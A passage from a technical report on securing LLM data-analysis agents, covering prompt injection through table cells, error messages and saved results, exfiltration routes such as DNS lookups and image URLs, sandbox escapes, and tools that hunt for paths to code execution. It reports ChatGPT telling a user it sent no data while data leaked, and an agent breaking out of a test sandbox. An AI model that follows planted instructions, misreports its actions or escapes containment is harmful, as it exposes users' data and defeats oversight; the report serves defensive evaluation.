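So far the distributor has gained nothing, because the contacts are still inside the wholesaler's system. In the direct attack on PandasAI, the attacker received the answer directly. Here the distributor needs a way to get the data out, such as an agent that can send email or write to a table the distributor can read. An evaluator tracing this kind of attack should record each such exit as well as each execution sink.

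*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) describes an early version of this attack on a job-listings website. An attacker put instructions in a job description, and an honest user later asked for all the descriptions. The agent, which used GPT-3.5, followed the instructions and changed another person's email address in the database. It then answered the user's question correctly, leaving out the attacker's listing. This worked in all 30 attempts. A simpler attack made the assistant deny that there were any listings. It always worked on a design that ran one query per question, but succeeded in only 60% of attempts on the agent.

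*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested a group of agents with working access control. One agent wrote SQL, another sent email, and an orchestrator divided the work between them. The attacker could write in a department-name field but had no right to see a private table of social security numbers, and the SQL agent couldn't reach that table when she used the system herself. She could, however, put an instruction in the field. When a colleague with access to the table asked which department Mark worked in, the SQL agent could read the instruction, fetch the numbers and have them emailed to her.

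The results varied widely between the five models, each tested in 3,000 runs. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine questions, while o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them in this setup. But when Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and replaced the instruction with one to copy the numbers into a public table, Claude Sonnet 4 complied in as many as one run in 78. They suggest that its training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular.

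A careful orchestrator also gave little protection when a weaker model read the data. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the SQL agent, the system leaked about once every 6 to 16 questions. The smaller model had paraphrased the instruction, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording. Evaluators should therefore test the combination of models the company uses.

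Low rates can still be dangerous when many people use a system. Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak in one question in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming each person asks one question a day. All five models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

### Everything the model reads is a source

For an agent, the list of sources has to include everything that can enter a prompt, no matter who typed the question. The table shows the main additions.

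| Source | Who may have written it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Table cell | A customer, supplier or colleague | When a preview or query result includes the row |
| Column name or description | Whoever created or uploaded the table | Often with every question about the table |
| Uploaded document | Anyone whose file a user opens | When the agent looks for background information |
| Saved result | An outsider or an earlier user | When a new question resembles an old one |
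| Error message | Whoever wrote the value it quotes | When the application asks the model to correct its code |

Where an attacker places hostile text affects how often it works. Wang and colleagues found that false facts in descriptive fields often had no effect, because the agents didn't reliably read those fields during ordinary analysis. Column names are a better place for hostile text if the application includes them in every prompt.

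Error messages are easy to miss because the application seems to write them itself. If Python can't turn a cell into a number, its message quotes the cell:

`could not convert string to float: 'see note'`

An application that asks the model to correct failed code usually sends it the error message, which may quote a value from the data. A cell in row 40,000 can therefore reach the model even if the application shows it only the first five rows. Removing the quoted value from the message would prevent this, but the model would then have less information for the repair.

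Hostile text can also reach the model through query results. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Park of the security company Trend Micro, divides a database agent's work into four steps: classifying the question, writing the SQL, running it and summarising the result. Park hid an instruction in stored customer text. When a customer-service worker asked about a purchase, the model read the instruction while summarising the result and sent colleagues a phishing email. Inspecting only the SQL would not have revealed the attack, because the query itself was harmless.

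Park also describes how an attacker could plant an entry in a store of saved results. The agent in this example looks up old results by similarity of meaning, so one planted entry can affect everyone who asks a related question. Deleting the original comment might not help if the copy stays in the store, so evaluators should check whether a deletion also removes saved copies.

An attack may also alter the user's other files. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park shows how an injected instruction could start a background program in the sandbox that ChatGPT uses for data analysis. The program could replace links in the user's uploaded documents for the rest of the session, which could last hours. The user might then send the altered documents to other people.

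An evaluator needs at least two accounts to test this route, because the attacker and the victim are different people. The evaluator uses one account, with an outsider's permissions, to plant harmless marked text, and another, with an employee's permissions, to ask an ordinary question. With a single account, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had crossed a boundary between users.

### When a permitted query returns the wrong person's data

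Some of these attacks harm people without running any code outside the database. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an agent that reads customer support tickets. An instruction in a ticket makes the agent look up login tokens and post them in a public comment thread, using tools its owners approved. Isolating the agent and the database in containers doesn't prevent this, because both are acting within their permissions.

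The evaluator should therefore assess two kinds of harm separately. The harm from hostile code depends mainly on what the process can reach and whether a sandbox confines it. For permitted queries, the evaluator needs to check whether the person who receives the answer has a right to see every row in it.

Park argues that role-based permissions, which set out what each kind of user may do, control access to tables but not to the rows inside them. That is true of ordinary table permissions, but PostgreSQL, the database in the example, can also restrict access to rows. These restrictions work only if the database can identify the user, which it can't do when an agent connects through one shared account with full access. The developer therefore has to pass on the user's identity or give each user a separate connection.

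Even without an attacker, a question can return rows the user isn't allowed to see. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) had a model write SQL for 100 questions about car dealerships, asked by imaginary users with different access rights. For instance, a regional manager could see only dealers in her region. When the model received exact definitions of every business measure but no access policy, its queries broke the row restrictions on 35% to 47% of questions.

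Nobody had told the model what each user could see, which makes this result less surprising. Pillai's full system added the user's policy to the prompt and checked every query before running it, sending faulty ones back for up to three revisions. Violations fell to zero, but the system used about five times as many tokens and took about 1.3 times as long to respond. However, the system and the evaluation used the same checks, so a mistake in them could let a bad query through and also leave it out of the violation count.

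The experiment changed two things together, so it can't show whether the policy would have been enough without the checks. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) provides that evidence. Fei and Yang gave models the access rules for each user's role and tested them on 21,502 combinations of question and role across 53 databases. Many models, especially those with publicly available weights, still wrote forbidden queries. Some followed the rules in their reasoning but then broke them in the final SQL. Fei and Yang want models to follow access rules better so that users get fewer failed requests, but they leave enforcement to the database.

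Even a database that enforces every rule can disclose a secret when permitted answers are combined. Suppose an analyst may see total commission for any sales team but not what one person earned. She asks for the northern team's total, then for the same total without Maria. The difference is Maria's commission. Refusing totals for very small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups can be large.

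Wang and colleagues tested attacks in which a user combined answers in this way, and others in which the agent planned the queries itself. Success rates ranged from 8% to 44% on the open-source systems. Attacks succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery and 2% on Databricks. They recommend tracking what a whole session has disclosed, because checking each query alone misses the combination. An analyst could still spread the questions over several sessions or ask a colleague for the second total, so the company would need to keep this record beyond a single session.

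### Replacing generated code with fixed tools

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should write no code. Instead, the model gets 100 predefined tools and can use the data only through them. For example, one tool keeps the rows that meet a condition, and another calculates the mean of a column. The tools can't change the original data. If a result is a table, the tool saves it in a temporary file and gives the model only the file's name.

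The researchers removed several tools that would have shown the model individual rows, including one that returned a random sample. They also cut error messages to 500 characters. Planted Python cannot run in this design unless a tool treats its arguments as code, as Semantic Kernel's search filter did.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, K and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 2,063 questions about small tables. Each model answered the questions once by writing Python and once by calling tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

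| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Python | 98.8 | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, tools | 97.3 | 89.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Python | 97.5 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, tools | 93.4 | 81.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Python | 86.4 | 72.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tools | 65.5 | 17.1 | 7.5 |

The largest models answered easy questions, such as finding the highest water use recorded for Japan, almost as well with tools as with Python. A hard question might require removing unusual rows, choosing countries by rainfall and then comparing two percentiles. A model can do this in one reply by writing a Python program, but gpt-oss-120b needed about 17 turns on average to answer a hard question with tools. It reached the 40-turn limit on 15% of hard questions, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap between tools and Python.

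When K and colleagues changed the capitalization or punctuation of column names in the hard questions, gpt-oss-120b's score with tools fell from 69.6% to 61.0%. The model could have recovered by retrieving the list of columns with one or two extra calls. They didn't report Python scores for the altered questions, so the effect of the same change on generated code is unknown.

The tools were sufficient for at least 85.1% of the hard questions. K and colleagues measured this by giving two models a correct Python solution as a hint and counting the questions that either model could then solve with tools. The hint raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 74.9%. K and colleagues suggest that a model could write Python as a plan, without running it, and then carry out the plan with tools. The model's own plan would sometimes be wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller. The hint also included five rows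 of the table, which would bring back a source that the design is meant to remove.

The selection of questions makes the comparison less certain. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of five models wrote working programs for it and all the answers agreed, and this rule favours Python. But the model that wrote the questions was told to make them solvable with the tools, so the test understates how much analysis the tools rule out. Every question concerns one file and has a single number or piece of text as its answer, which excludes charts and comparisons between tables. An agent limited to the tools could forecast sales only if somebody had already written a forecasting tool. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) makes a similar objection to agents restricted to predefined queries, because their developers have to predict what data every future task will need.

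K and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't attack their tools, which a language model wrote. They acknowledge that code written and checked by people would be safer.

Fixed tools don't solve the problem of permitted queries either. With the two tools described above, a user could keep only Maria's row and ask for the mean of the commission column, and the result would be her commission. K and colleagues accept that summary figures can leak private information if someone asks enough questions. Limits on the number of calls reduce the risk, but the tools still need information about whose data each user may see.

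Another option is to keep generated code but never show the model any results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent whose model writes the query and the analysis code before either runs. The model never reads the table cells, so instructions in them can't influence it. The agent can still produce a chart or a forecast, but it can't look at a strange result and try again. It still needs a sandbox, because the person asking the question can be hostile and any column names in the prompt can carry instructions.

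*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) uses the same separation and saves the model's formula, so the application can repeat an analysis on new data without another model call. This suits a monthly sales report well, because someone can review the formula once and then reuse it. It is less useful for an analyst who asks a different question every time, for whom fixed tools could handle the simple questions and a sandbox could run generated code for the rest.

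## Enterprise agents tested in 2026: what a sandbox contains and what it leaves open

A company that runs generated code in a sandbox still has to decide who may use the agent, what the sandbox may contact and which passwords it holds. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes six months of assessments by NVIDIA's red team, which found failures in all three areas. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that work around the clock, and most took instructions through a chat service.

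When an agent was exploitable, the team typically found the same four failures: too many people could use it, its tools could run arbitrary code, it could contact any outside address, and it could read secrets such as API keys in plain text.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, how many it broke into or how often each failure occurred. It calls weak access control the most common failure, but that failure could have affected nearly every agent or only slightly more agents than the next one did. The account is therefore more useful for explaining how the failures combine than for estimating how common they are. Few of the agents seem to have been analytics products, although a data agent that runs Python has the same parts.

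### Who can use the agent

Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone who could log in to the internal network, so a colleague could use an agent with another user's rights. The testers could often collect the credentials too and use them elsewhere.

Restricting each agent to named users stops anyone else from giving it instructions, and NVIDIA found agents that ignored unauthorised users significantly harder to test. But the restriction doesn't stop a dishonest permitted user or an instruction hidden in a table. NVIDIA therefore also recommends limiting the agent to the permissions of the person asking. This helps less when an honest manager with broad permissions triggers the hidden instruction.

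Permissions can also go wrong when an application copies documents into a store for the model to search. In earlier advice, NVIDIA describes stores that developers filled using an account with too much access. It also describes stores that were slow to reflect changes in permissions, so a clerk who had lost access to the payroll might still get answers from it the next day.

To check access control, an evaluator can send a harmless question through every channel the agent uses, from an account that isn't on the agent's list. The agent should not answer. The evaluator can then ask the same question from two permitted accounts with different rights and compare the rows returned. The evaluator can also remove a right and ask again to see how long the old permission lasts.

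### What the code can do on its machine

NVIDIA considers arbitrary code execution the highest-impact risk in an agent that an attacker can reach. Many agents have a command shell because it saves developers from writing a separate tool for each task. Some developers allow only approved commands, but these often include commands that run tests or install packages, which can run an attacker's code. Even without a shell, an attacker can get code to run if the agent can write to a settings file that another program later runs.

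NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system should enforce the sandbox's limits. An application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but if the call starts another program, the application can't monitor or control what that program does. An operating-system rule covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

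NVIDIA treats three such rules as mandatory: no connections except to known-good addresses, no writing outside the agent's workspace, and no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. Those files need protection because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. For other exceptions, NVIDIA wants a person to approve each action every time, since a saved approval could later cover a hostile action. It also warns that people who see many approval requests start accepting them without reading them, so approval works best as a rare fallback.

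These rules don't protect files inside the workspace, and they may not cover every tool. Many agents confine only the command shell, while tools for editing or searching files run outside the sandbox, as Semantic Kernel's file-transfer function did. An evaluator should use every tool to try to create a marker file inside the workspace, outside it and among the agent's settings, and only the attempt inside the workspace should succeed. Where a tool can run code, that code should also start a second program that makes the same attempts, because a check on tool calls alone could miss the second program.

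### What a network limit stops

An open network connection can let an attacker enter commands directly, as well as letting data out. When an agent had strict egress control, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They had to keep the agent on task, get past filters on its output and restart sessions when it began to refuse.

The testers still persuaded agents, over several exchanges, to reveal credentials in the chat. The network rule worked correctly, but it couldn't block the chat because users needed the chat to use the product.

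An outsider who hides an instruction in a table can't read the chat, but the user's browser can send them private data from it. NVIDIA describes replies that contain an image whose web address includes private data. When the browser fetches the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. The sandbox's rules don't apply because the request comes from the user's computer. The application can prevent this by loading images only from sites on an approved list. For links, it can show the full address before the user opens it.

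Developers also overlook name lookups. Before a program contacts a website, it normally asks DNS, the internet's directory, for the site's numerical address, and that request can carry data out of the sandbox. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's data-analysis sandbox blocked ordinary internet traffic but still allowed these lookups. In the security researchers' demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the uploaded data anywhere while their server was receiving it. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

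Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had the same problem in a service that runs code for AI agents. AWS had advertised the service's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust reported the open DNS lookups in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the DNS route on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Until then, the possible damage depended largely on the permissions each customer had given the sandbox. A default role in AWS's starter kit allowed the sandbox to read all the customer's cloud storage files and stored secrets.

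An evaluator should test the network from inside the sandbox by trying to reach an approved address and a forbidden one, and by looking up a domain name that the evaluator controls. The evaluator also needs to monitor these requests from outside the sandbox, because a request may have left even if the sandbox shows an error.

The settings need careful reading too. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the manual for a cloud company's sandbox, shows how easily a developer could misunderstand them:

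- The default policy allows all outgoing traffic, so a developer who creates a sandbox and changes nothing has no egress control.
- The strictest policy blocks lookups as well as connections, but a policy that allows only certain numerical addresses leaves lookups open.
- A rule that allows a site by name doesn't always determine which site answers, because several sites can share a server.

Data can also leave a sandbox through approved services. Lasso, a security company, tested an early version of software built on OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. The default settings allowed access to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Lasso points out that access policies can restrict where an agent sends data but can't be used to determine why it is sending it.

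Many analytics tasks need a network connection only at the start. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, suggests installing packages during a trusted setup stage and then removing network access before generated code runs. Tuttle works for Vercel, which sells this feature, but the advice would suit most sales forecasting tasks in any company's sandbox.

### Keeping secrets away from generated code

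NVIDIA considers it reasonable to keep API keys in environment variables when a container runs only the company's own code, but not when an agent can run commands there. The testers also found secrets in command histories, code repositories and files where command-line tools save logins.

NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate manager and giving a task only a short-lived credential with narrow permissions. A broker outside the sandbox can go further by adding the credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox. Tuttle describes how Vercel's firewall does this, so code in the sandbox never has the key and can't copy it for later use.

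The code can still use the key's permissions while the sandbox is running. If the key permits deleting records, a hostile program may be able to send a deletion request that the broker then signs. The key should therefore permit only what the task needs, and the broker should reject other kinds of request. Vercel's firewall needs an extra rule to do this because, according to Vercel, a request that matches none of the rules for an approved site still goes through, but without the key.

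The broker can also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that an update to a third-party agent kit, an add-on the developer had already approved, could redirect API keys to an attacker's server. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, version 0.55.0 fixed the flaw.

An evaluator can test a broker with a recognisable dummy key. The key shouldn't appear in the sandbox's files, settings or logs, or in the agent's replies. The evaluator should also send a request that the task doesn't need and check that the broker refuses it. It is then worth updating an approved add-on and repeating both tests.

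### The same hostile code in three environments

Suppose an outsider puts a note in a wholesaler's sales table that makes the model add lines to its program for ranking countries. The extra lines read every file and setting they can reach, try to send what they read to an outside address, and try to change other files. The program then returns the correct five countries.

In the first environment, the application runs the program with `exec` in its own process. In the second, all users share one container, which has an ordinary network connection and holds the key for the model service. In the third, each user has a separate virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software) with no network connection and no secrets. A trusted service copies in the table before the program starts.

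| What the attacker gains | Application process | Shared container | Separate sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Everything the application can read, including its database and other users' sessions | The current table, and any tables or results that other users left there | The tables loaded for this user |
| Credentials | The application's API keys and database login | The model-service key | None |
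| Outside contact | Any address the server can contact | Any address the container can contact | None directly |
| Changes | Other users' answers, and possibly the application's own files | Other users' files in the container | This user's files and answers |
| Access to the host | Immediate, with the application's permissions | Only through a further flaw or a bad setting | Only through a flaw in the virtual machine or a helper outside it |

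The shared container keeps the attacker out of the application's process, which is a substantial improvement. But the users' data is still in one place, and the attacker can send it out.

Containers on one machine also share its kernel, the core of the operating system. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that let an ordinary account gain full control of a machine. Because containers share some memory, hostile code in one could affect the others and the host. The flaw dated from 2017, and a working public exploit appeared within a day of its disclosure on 29 April 2026. No Linux distribution had shipped a repaired kernel when CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, issued its warning.

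A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the host. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for this reason and says the overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes another option, gVisor, which puts a layer of software between the code and the host's kernel. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but warns that its protection may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

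In the third environment, the outsider can still waste computing time or falsify the answer the manager receives. The hostile code can read the sales table, but it can send data out only through a channel such as an image in the reply. If the manager had written the hostile code herself, she would gain only data she could already see, provided the trusted service had checked her permissions.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design close to the third environment. Each user gets a virtual machine behind the company's login, a proxy holds the secrets, and before every action, software checks that the security rules are active. The design blocks network traffic by default but allows approved services, which many agents need. Old files and credentials can build up in a machine that one person uses for months, so NVIDIA suggests creating a fresh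 sandbox for each task or rebuilding the machine regularly, for example once a week.

### Why instructions and model-based judges come last

The protection NVIDIA's testers found most often was an instruction to the model to avoid dangerous behaviour. Some developers added a second model to check the first model's input or output. NVIDIA ranks both measures below limits enforced outside the model, because an attacker who can manipulate one model can often manipulate the other.

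Its testers succeeded by posing as administrators or as people fixing a fault, by leading the agent towards a forbidden action in small steps, and by hiding hostile code inside routine work. The last tactic is particularly hard for a judge to catch. Installing a package is a normal request, and a judge that always refused it would make a coding agent much less useful. A network rule blocks a forbidden connection however convincing the stated reason is.

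NVIDIA ranks eight measures in rough order of importance. Access control comes first, followed by sandboxing, egress control and protection of secrets, and using recent models comes last. NVIDIA says newer models are harder to manipulate and can make better judges, but that people with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues' tests of DB-GPT with different models fit this view. NVIDIA gives no figures for how much time or expertise is needed.

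The network rule couldn't stop the credentials from leaking through the chat, but a less easily persuaded model might have, which is a partial argument for giving the model more weight. NVIDIA's remedy of keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is more reliable, but it can't work for the sales table, which the agent has to read. To protect that table, the company depends on giving the agent only the rows that the person asking may see.

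### Testing the sandbox itself

Limits outside the model are still software, and several failed in 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports an October finding by AIR, a security start-up, about Vercel's sandbox. The sandbox could restrict code to approved servers, but AIR showed that code inside it could exploit how servers check digital certificates to make an approved server pass data to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so a record of its connections would have looked normal.

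Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix, and none was available when Smalley wrote. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. GitLab (2026) describes an earlier case involving a similar weakness, in which an AI agent left its test sandbox through a flaw in an approved package service and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

The simplest precaution for an analytics application is to approve no destinations while generated code runs, which should leave no server to pass the data on. If the code does need a service, the evaluator should also trace what else that service can contact.

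The barrier between the sandbox and its host also needs testing. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) concludes that developers can no longer rely on a virtual machine alone to contain a sufficiently advanced AI agent. In October 2026, Vercel's chief executive confirmed that a researcher had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that many virtual machines depend on. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the researcher claimed to have escaped from a virtual machine and gained full control of its host. Vercel had not yet published the affected versions or the conditions for the attack, so other companies couldn't tell whether the flaw affected them.

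The researcher found the flaw through a reward programme of up to $1 million that Vercel had opened in August to test the virtual machine and the network controls. Few companies can pay for testing on that scale, but an evaluator can record the versions and settings of the sandbox, its host and its broker, and repeat the tests whenever one of them changes. The company can also keep its payroll and customer databases off the machine that hosts the sandbox, so there is less data to steal if code escapes.

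## Automated searches for paths from prompt to execution

An evaluator can confine generated code only after finding every place where it runs. The manual trace of PandasAI followed one path through one library. Tracing every path by hand would take far too long in a large framework such as LangChain, whose 2023 version had more than 1,600 Python files. Several research teams have since built tools that automate much of the tracing.

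The tools combine two methods. Static tracing reads the source code without running it, so it can cover features nobody thought to test, but it may report paths that no real input could follow. Dynamic tracing runs the application and records what happens, so it can produce a working demonstration of a flaw, but only on paths the test inputs reach.

### LLMSmith: searching backwards from `exec`

Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith (2024) to find the flaws behind their attacks on 51 applications. It searches frameworks for vulnerable interfaces, meaning functions that a framework offers to application developers and that can end up running an attacker's code. The definition in symbols is:

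`∀A_v [ A_v(I_user) → ∃E [ E(C) ∧ (C ∈ M(I_user) ∨ C ∈ I_user) ] ]`

Here `A_v` is a vulnerable interface, `I_user` is the user's input, `M` is the model, `C` is runnable code and `E` is a function that executes code. In words, whenever a vulnerable interface receives a user's input, some function executes code that comes either from the model's reply to that input or from the input itself. (The paper shortens the last condition to `I_user`, which presumably means the same.)

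The definition leaves out where the code runs, so it also fits Auto-GPT. Liu and colleagues found no flaw in Auto-GPT because it runs code in containers.

LLMSmith works backwards from the execution sink. In LangChain's data-frame agent, the search goes like this:

1. LLMSmith starts with `exec` and looks for files that mention it.
2. For those files only, it builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which. The graph shows that `exec` is called by `_run`, a function belonging to a class named `PythonAstREPLTool`.
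3. It then looks for whatever calls `_run`. LangChain's agent does this indirectly, so LLMSmith checks the related classes and finds where the program creates the tool.
4. This leads to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which loads the tool and returns an agent. Application developers call this function themselves, so the search stops.

Read forwards, the chain is the ordinary route from a user's question to `exec`.

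Searching backward from the sink, the call that runs the code, is much faster than mapping the whole program because few files mention `exec`. PyCG, an existing tool that maps function calls, had produced no result for the whole of LangChain after more than 24 hours. LLMSmith, which runs PyCG on a few files at a time, took 4.4 seconds. Across 11 frameworks, LLMSmith found 51 call chains in about 44 seconds, while PyCG alone found 13.

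A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that the user's input reaches the sink, because the last function might always run the same line of code. LLMSmith doesn't track data flow, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. This was manageable because most chains were short, averaging between two and six functions in every framework.

The search found 20 flaws in the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed access to files. Framework developers confirmed 17. Each interface is counted separately, so three LangChain functions that share one CVE count as three flaws.

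### From frameworks to live applications

To see whether the flaws mattered in practice, the team searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable interfaces from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, and found 453. LLMSmith searched their descriptions for the address of a working website, and 24 applications remained after manual checks. The team found another 27, mostly without public source code, by searching app directories for words common in the first group's descriptions, such as "data analysis" and "csv". The total of 51 applications matches the number of call chains only by coincidence.

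Liu and colleagues exploited 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications in the first group but only three of the 27 in the second. They attribute the difference to the first group's source code, which let them confirm that a flaw existed and plan the attack. The second group also included more applications that couldn't run code at all.

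Most of the 34 failures provide little evidence about defences, because thirteen applications malfunctioned and ten could not run code. Only two ran code behind a protection that stopped the attack.

### AgentFuzz: revising a question until it reaches the sink

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for a particular failure. Conventional fuzzers make small random changes to the input, such as flipping a bit. Such changes are of little use with an agent, which chooses a tool based on what the question means. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which instead writes and revises questions in ordinary language.

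AgentFuzz first uses static tracing to list the sinks and the functions that lead to them. A language model reads the functions' names and writes a question likely to trigger them. If a function called `calculator` leads to `eval`, for example, the model might ask the agent to work out 3 × (4 + 5). AgentFuzz sends the question to the running agent, records which functions run, and gives the question a score:

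`F = 0.5 S + 0.5 D − P`

`S` is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of those leading to the sink. `D` is 1 divided by the number of steps remaining between the run and the sink, or 0 if AgentFuzz has found no route. `P` is a penalty that stops the search from getting stuck. It is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked this question for revision, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked any question aimed at the same chain.

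For example, two questions might target the same chain. The first has a rating of 8, came within two steps of the sink, and has been picked four times, so it scores 4 + 0.25 − 1.2 = 3.05. The second has a rating of 7, no known route and no previous picks, so it scores 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1, and AgentFuzz revises it next.

The rating can add up to 5 points and the distance normally no more than 0.5, so the search depends mainly on meaning. The team's own tests suggest that this is sensible. The full version of AgentFuzz found 34 flaws, compared with 27 without the rating and 26 when it picked questions at random.

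AgentFuzz revises the question in one of two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a model rewrites the question to describe the right one. In the paper's example, an agent has one tool that searches documents and another that searches them after checking permissions, and only the second contains `eval`. A question about searching reaches the first tool, so the revised question also asks for a permission check. If the right tool runs but a condition in its code keeps execution from reaching the sink, AgentFuzz calculates what text would meet the condition and puts it into the matching part of the question. The loop ends when a harmless test value reaches the sink or the limit of five minutes per sink runs out.

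The team ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, which together contain 828 calls to sensitive functions. It found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. Eighteen involved running code or commands, ten let an attacker make the server contact an address the attacker chose, and six involved SQL or page templates.

### ChainFuzzer: following data from one tool to the next

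AgentFuzz looks for a single question that triggers a single tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that such a search can miss. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step suits the request, but together they let the agent run code from a stranger's web page.

ChainFuzzer starts with tools in which an input can influence what reaches a sink, and works backwards to other tools that could supply that input. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one can save content to a file or database that the other later reads. These rules produce many sequences that no sensible agent would follow, so ChainFuzzer uses a language model to discard them. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining sequences by hand and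 found 183 correct at every link.

Getting the agent to follow a given sequence is harder, because it may skip a step or choose another tool. ChainFuzzer writes a step-by-step request, runs it, and compares the agent's actions with the intended sequence. If they differ, it changes only the part of the request that failed and tries again. For instance, if the agent tried to run a file that didn't exist yet, ChainFuzzer adds an instruction to save the file first. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, first drafts worked in 27% of runs and repaired requests in 95%.

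ChainFuzzer places test content either in the user's request or in material that the agent will read, then checks whether it reaches the sink. In a test of 20 applications with 998 tools, it found 365 flaws in 19 of them, and 302 of the flaws needed more than one tool. In 140 cases, the test content came from outside material such as a web page, so an honest user could have triggered the attack.

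The increase from 34 flaws to 365 is partly due to how the teams counted them. ChainFuzzer found 199 tools containing a reachable sink, so many of its flaws must share a tool, and one repair might remove several. For command injection, Wu and colleagues counted a success when test content reached the function that runs commands, even if they observed no effect. Some of those commands might have run in a container where they could do little harm. The paper reports no CVEs or confirmations from developers, whereas the AgentFuzz team had received 23 CVE identifiers.

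The total also depends on a persistent attacker. ChainFuzzer confirmed 132 flaws when the team turned off the stage that varies the test content after a model refuses it. Wu and colleagues include this stage to expose tool weaknesses that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. NVIDIA used a stub in place of a model for the same reason.

### Why LLMSmith's error rate differs between papers

Liu and colleagues give LLMSmith a false-positive rate of 13.7%. The AgentFuzz team ran LLMSmith on its own 20 applications and found that only 2.92% of its reports were correct, compared with 100% for AgentFuzz. The paper describes this as 33 times higher precision, where precision means the share of reports that are correct. (100% is about 34 times as high as 2.92%, or 33 times higher.)

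| | LLMSmith, tested by its own team | LLMSmith, tested by the AgentFuzz team | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code searched | 11 frameworks | 20 applications | 20 applications |
| One result | A call chain | A call chain reported as a flaw | A question whose test value reached a sink |
| Correct if | The researchers could make the chain run arbitrary code | An attacker could exploit it in the application | An attacker could exploit it in the application |
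| Correct results | 44 of 51 | 10 of 342 | 34 of 34 |

The 13.7% error rate comes from the seven chains, out of 51, that the researchers could not get to run arbitrary code. LLMSmith had traced six of those seven correctly, so the error rate falls to 2.0% if a correct result means only that the chain exists in the code.

Applications are harder for automated searches to assess than frameworks. A framework's public functions usually pass on input from a developer or user, so a call chain from one of them to `exec` is quite likely to be dangerous. An application contains many calls to sensitive functions that no user can influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list these calls among the main causes of LLMSmith's 332 false reports, along with wrongly linked functions and checks that LLMSmith couldn't recognise.

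The tools also report different kinds of results. LLMSmith lists candidate chains that its designers expected people to check by hand, while AgentFuzz reports a result only after a test value has reached the sink, which makes false reports unlikely. Both papers' figures can therefore be right, but the lower one is a better guide to how much checking LLMSmith's results will need when someone runs it on an application.

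LLMSmith also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws in those applications. It missed 16 because its list of sinks contained only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`, which a longer list would fix. It missed the other nine because of a problem with Python that is harder to fix.

### What static tracing misses in Python

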